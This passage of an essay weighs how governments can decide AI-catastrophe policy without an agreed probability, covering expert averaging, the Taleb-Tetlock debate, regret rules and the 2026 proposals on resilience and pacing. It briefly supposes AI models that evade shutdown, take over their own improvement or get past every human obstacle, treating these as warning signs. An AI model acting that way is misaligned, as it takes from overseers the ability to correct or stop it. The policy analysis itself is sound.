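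The right method depends on why the experts disagree. If each has a different theory and only one can be right, they are like the three urns, and the minister should average their probabilities. If they share a theory and have each weighed all the evidence, their differences may be mostly noise, and a geometric mean may be a better guess at what they would say without it. The first case seems closer to the truth for AI, because Ruth and Omar disagree about what kind of technology it is.

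Even the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is right only when the outcome is proportional to the probability. Suppose humanity's yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 10,000. Its expected survival time is then 100 or 10,000 years, which averages 5,050 years. Averaging the risks first would give 198 years. It is safer to work out the outcome under each theory and then average the outcomes.

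The theory that implies a risk of one in 100 accounts for 91% of the minister's average. If the lowest figure were one in a billion instead of one in 100,000, the arithmetic mean would still be 0.37%, whereas the geometric mean would fall to one in 46,000. So the minister needs to judge how much credence the alarming theory deserves, but not whether the sceptical theory implies one in 100,000 or one in a billion. A credence of 5% in the alarming theory would be enough, because even with the other 95% on one in 100,000, the mean is slightly above one in 2,000.

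This makes the argument for precaution less dependent on a calibrated one-in-a-thousand estimate but also easier to abuse, because somebody could give almost any frightening theory a 5% credence.

### Other alarms at one in a thousand

Technologies other than AI might also cause disasters, and Tetlock and colleagues warn that a strict precautionary principle would let anyone veto a technology by describing a bad enough outcome. They mention genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. They agree that society should plan more for systemic risks, but say that serious planning "becomes very expensive very fast".

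If a government accepted ten alarms like Ruth's and paid for a measure against each, it would spend 1% of a year's world output. A thousand would cost an entire year's output. If those thousand disasters were independent and each really had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening by 2100, there would also be a 63% chance of at least one happening by then. So someone who accepts all thousand alarms has to believe that a catastrophe will probably happen this century.

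If there are many alarms, a government should compare them rather than ignore them all. If it can afford only ten measures, it should choose the ten that remove the most expected loss for their cost. This mostly requires ranking, which people may do well even when their absolute figures are as unstable as the college graduates' were. The ranking stays the same if people exaggerate every risk by the same factor. But it becomes unreliable if those who study AI exaggerate more than those who study pandemics, and nobody can check that either.

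### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor object at an earlier step, putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They consider this especially important when a policy hurts some people much more than others. A ban on releasing models openly, for example, would hurt the people and companies who benefit from open models.

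For threats to survival that can spread and multiply, Taleb and colleagues demand "evidence of no harm" instead of evidence of harm, which puts the burden of proof on those who claim safety. Nobody can supply either kind of proof about AI catastrophe, so the outcome depends on which side has the burden.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would make things worse. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether governments shouldn't also check that their policies help if the risk is high.

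The reader is right about the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their point is about what a government owes the people it restricts. That is fair, but a government also owes something to the people who might die in a catastrophe, and HSE's rules already put part of the burden on whoever creates a risk. It seems reasonable to ask for more evidence for heavier restrictions. Requiring a company to report dangerous incidents restricts it very little, so it should need much less evidence than a ban.

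### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare the argument to Pascal's wager, the idea that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever live. If they value that loss at a billion years' output instead of 20, the break-even probability in the example falls from one in 2,000 to one in 100 billion. Omar would then have to pay too, as would almost anyone who didn't put the risk at exactly zero.

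Philosophers disagree about what to do in such cases. In Nick Bostrom's story *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises Pascal an enormous reward for handing over his wallet. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes the deal look good.

An obvious response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but whether a risk falls below it can depend on the period considered. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of one in 10,000, which he took to be a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, a risk such men don't worry about. A government that used Buffon's rule would take Ruth's one in a thousand seriously if it considered the whole century at once. But spread over 74 years, the risk is one in 74,000 a year, so the government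 would ignore it if it considered one year at a time.

Giving up the threshold also creates a problem. Suppose someone will always accept a 1% cut in their chance of winning in return for a prize ten times as good. Each trade looks sensible, but after 1,000 trades they have exchanged a certain prize for a one-in-23,000 chance of an unimaginably large one. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas generalized this by proving that any theory must sometimes give up a sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous, or sometimes refuse a vast gain because of a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for accepting gambles on tiny chances of enormous gains.

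Ruth mostly doesn't need to settle this debate. One in a thousand isn't tiny by the debate's standards, since engineers routinely design power stations to withstand shaking that is less likely than that in any given year. Her argument also works if the loss is 20 years' output and future generations aren't counted. The debate matters much more for someone who accepts Omar's estimate of one in a million and still wants expensive precautions.

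### Taleb against Tetlock

Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock have argued about whether probabilities like these are the right thing to estimate. Their exchange grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the scientist John Ioannidis warned against making decisions without reliable data. Taleb and colleagues replied that it was a mistake to wait for data, and also a mistake to forecast the pandemic with a single number.

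Pandemic deaths have a fat-tailed distribution, so a few pandemics account for most of the deaths and the average is very unstable. If a distribution follows the 80/20 pattern, it takes about 10¹⁴ observations to estimate its average as reliably as 30 observations would for a bell curve. The tail for pandemics seems to be fatter still, and the average may never stabilize, however much data anyone collects.

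Taleb and colleagues argue that uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution. If you have doubts about the pilot, you get off the plane while you still can. When growth is exponential, uncertainty about the rate raises the expected number of cases. Suppose an outbreak has 100 cases and grows continuously at 50% a week, reaching about 15,000 cases after ten weeks. If the rate is instead equally likely to be 30% or 70%, the average rate is the same, but the expected number of cases is about 56,000.

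They also dismissed "superforecasting" as a masquerade. They objected to using forecasting tournaments to estimate the chance of passing a threshold, because extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, offers more rigorous methods.

Tetlock and colleagues answered in 2022 that their tournaments were never meant to assess extreme risks. They compared the criticism to dismissing scientists who improve eyesight by 30% because people still can't see predators miles away. They also thought the two approaches could work together, with forecasters getting better at telling real threats from false ones and policymakers deciding how many false alarms to tolerate.

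The superforecasters in the illustration catch half of real threats and raise alarms for 16% of false ones. To catch 84% of real threats, they would have to raise alarms for half of the false ones. A government that wanted to catch 99% would have to respond to alarms for 90% of the false ones. If one threat in a thousand is real, only about one alarm in 900 would be correct at that level.

Tetlock and colleagues mainly objected that Taleb's side needs probabilities too. Taleb and colleagues had accepted that some risk claims are frivolous, and had limited their precautionary rule to systemic risks that multiply. But deciding which stories are too implausible to act on still requires a tacit judgment of probability, and the mathematics of fat tails doesn't provide a cutoff.

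Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, rejected the offer of a truce. They distinguish the probability *P*(*K*) that a loss exceeds a threshold *K* from the expected loss *G* in the cases beyond it:

*G* = *K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity.

The second term accounts for how far losses exceed the threshold. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a war that kills more than a million people. The first term is 10,000 expected deaths. If the chance of exceeding *x* deaths falls in proportion to 1/*x*², the second term adds another 10,000. If it falls in proportion to 1/*x*^1.1, the second term adds 100,000. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the probability and differ more than fivefold on the expected deaths. If such wars became rarer but deadlier, the probability could fall while expected deaths rose.

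Their new result was that errors in probability can produce larger errors in size. If the chance of exceeding *x* falls in proportion to 1/√*x*, a tenfold error in a probability means a 100-fold error in the size of the event that has that probability. With fat enough tails, the expected error in size can be infinite even when the error in probability is small.

They also asked whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. It would matter only if the break-even probability for some decision lay between those figures, which must be rare. Tetlock and colleagues had already given a better example when they asked what a prudent American president would have done in autumn 2019 if early signs had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

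Taleb is right that the probability of passing a threshold can badly understate the expected loss. For human extinction, though, the probability determines the expected loss. Extinction would kill everyone, so the expected number of deaths is its probability times the population. His objection has more force against forecasts of smaller AI disasters, such as the chance of an incident that kills more than a thousand people.

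Tetlock's objection also seems right. Some people feared that particle colliders would turn the Earth into strange matter. That is a systemic risk that multiplies, so Taleb's restriction wouldn't exclude it. Others dismissed the fear because they thought the physics was very unlikely to work that way, which is a judgment of probability. Taleb's rule can still narrow the set of risks that call for precaution without using a probability, since it separates risks that spread, like a virus, from those that don't, like a car accident. AI that copies itself or improves its successors would probably count as something that multiplies. But a government can't use the rule to estimate how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe.

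His claim that uncertainty favours precaution also holds only partly for AI. Uncertainty about the risk raises the arithmetic mean if the middle estimate stays the same. But leaving a plane is safe and means giving up little, and people disagree about whether the same is true of slowing down AI.

### Deciding without a single figure

A government that can't agree on a figure may be able to agree on a range. Suppose the minister will say only that the risk is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. A cautious rule is to judge the measure by the highest probability in the range, in which case the minister should adopt it. If the measure must instead be beneficial at every probability in the range, the minister should reject it.

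Another option is to minimise the largest possible regret. Taking the measure when the risk is 1 in 100,000 wastes 0.098% of a year's output, and refusing it when the risk is 1 in 100 loses 1.9%, so the minister should take it. In a yes-or-no choice like this, the rule gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range, and the midpoint depends almost entirely on the upper end. Someone still has to justify ending the range at 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10 or 1 in 5,000.

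Safety margins work well when people know roughly how wrong an estimate could be. The Dutch build their dykes for extreme sea levels, including some that have never happened but are possible according to their models. HSE's tenfold bias towards safety would lower the break-even probability in the example to one in 20,000, which is about the same as Omar's estimate after he allowed for mistakes in his reasoning. But Ruth's and Omar's original estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. A margin that large would lower the break-even probability to one in two million, and would also justify acting on a great many other alarms.

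Reversible steps help because a government can stop paying for them if the danger turns out to be small. Suppose a large programme costs 1% of a year's output and removes a tenth of the risk, so that it breaks even if the risk is 1 in 200. The minister's average of 0.37% is too low to justify starting it immediately, which would have an expected loss of 0.27% of a year's output. But suppose a study costing 0.1% of a year's output would show which of the three theories is right. The minister would then run the programme only if the risk is 1 in 100, for an expected gain of 0.33% of a year's output, or 0.23% after paying for the study.

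The study has to finish before it is too late to act. Taleb and colleagues criticise what they call the delay fallacy, the belief that we should put off a decision because we will know more later. Evidence about rare disasters often arrives with the disaster itself. In the example, the study is worth its cost if it has at least a 30% chance of revealing a high risk in time.

Watching for early-warning indicators is a cheaper way to learn. Tetlock and colleagues suggest forecasting small events that may precede large ones, such as minor naval clashes before a war between the United States and China. For AI, evidence that leading models can evade shutdown would raise the estimate of the sceptics in the study of 22 people to 1%, which is above the programme's break-even probability. A government could agree in advance to start the programme if such evidence appeared, and so postpone much of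 the argument about today's probability.

An indicator is only useful if people react quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. A warning that comes six months before a catastrophe won't help a government that needs two years to pass a law.

Finally, some measures are worth taking whatever the risk of catastrophe is. If better computer security prevents more in losses from ordinary thefts and breakdowns than it costs, its break-even probability is zero, and Ruth and Omar can both support it. These measures are the easiest to justify, but a government still has to decide how much further to go. If it stops there, it has in effect decided that the risk is too small to be worth any extra spending.

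### Resilience or a speed limit

Two proposals from November 2026 respond very differently to the lack of a calibrated probability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad set of defences, of which making AI systems themselves safe is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected part and want it to become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on keeping such models out of the wrong hands. They accept that slowing AI development can provide valuable time, but criticise people who treat it as the main way to stay safe.

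Much of this would be worth doing whatever the probability of AI catastrophe. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is useful even if AI never threatens humanity. But the decision to put resilience at the centre depends on a judgment about AI. Kapoor and colleagues think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compare AI to electricity and the internet. If this view is wrong and some AI system can get past every human obstacle, resilience may help very little. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test for early signs of AI automating AI research, so their position allows them to change their minds.

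Narayanan and Kapoor also have thresholds. They accept that a 10% risk of extinction over a few decades would obviously be a top priority for society. They also say that Lina Khan's 15% estimate was about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism, which puts their limit for that label at around one in 6,700. They reject the published estimates, but to oppose restrictions on AI development they still need to believe the risk is well below 10%.

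Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the overall pace. He opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

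Amodei shifts attention from the size of the risk to how much a measure can reduce it. Some of his proposals, such as risk assessments and embedded evaluators, would also produce information that could narrow the range of risk estimates. But how long the speed limit should last still depends on the risk.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the wait may grow. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

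Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per model generation absurdly inadequate. He compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He argues that slowing to 50 isn't enough when you can't see the edge, and that waiting 14 days is more like slowing to 85. He assumes that six more generations of models remain before AI becomes extremely dangerous, in which case the waits add up to only 84 days.

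Häggström's driver knows that the Grand Canyon is close but doesn't need to know where the edge is, so the argument seems to work without a probability. In equally thick fog on a wide plain, though, slowing down might be enough. People who disagree with Häggström mostly doubt that there is a canyon nearby.

How long a wait is worthwhile depends strongly on the risk, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose AI progress is worth 5% of world output a year, a wait delays all of that benefit, and a catastrophe would cost 20 years' output. A 14-day wait then costs about 0.19% of a year's output and a 90-day wait about 1.2%. The table shows how much of the risk each wait would have to remove to be worth its cost.

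| Risk of catastrophe | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.04% of the risk | 0.25% of the risk |
| One in a thousand | 10% of the risk | 62% of the risk |
| One in a million | Never worth it | Never worth it |

Waiting probably does less harm than the table assumes, because Anthropic's wait applies only to research on future models and people can use the new model for other work in the meantime. Less harm would lower every figure, but to justify a given wait, someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% would still need it to remove only a 250th as large a share of the risk as Ruth would.
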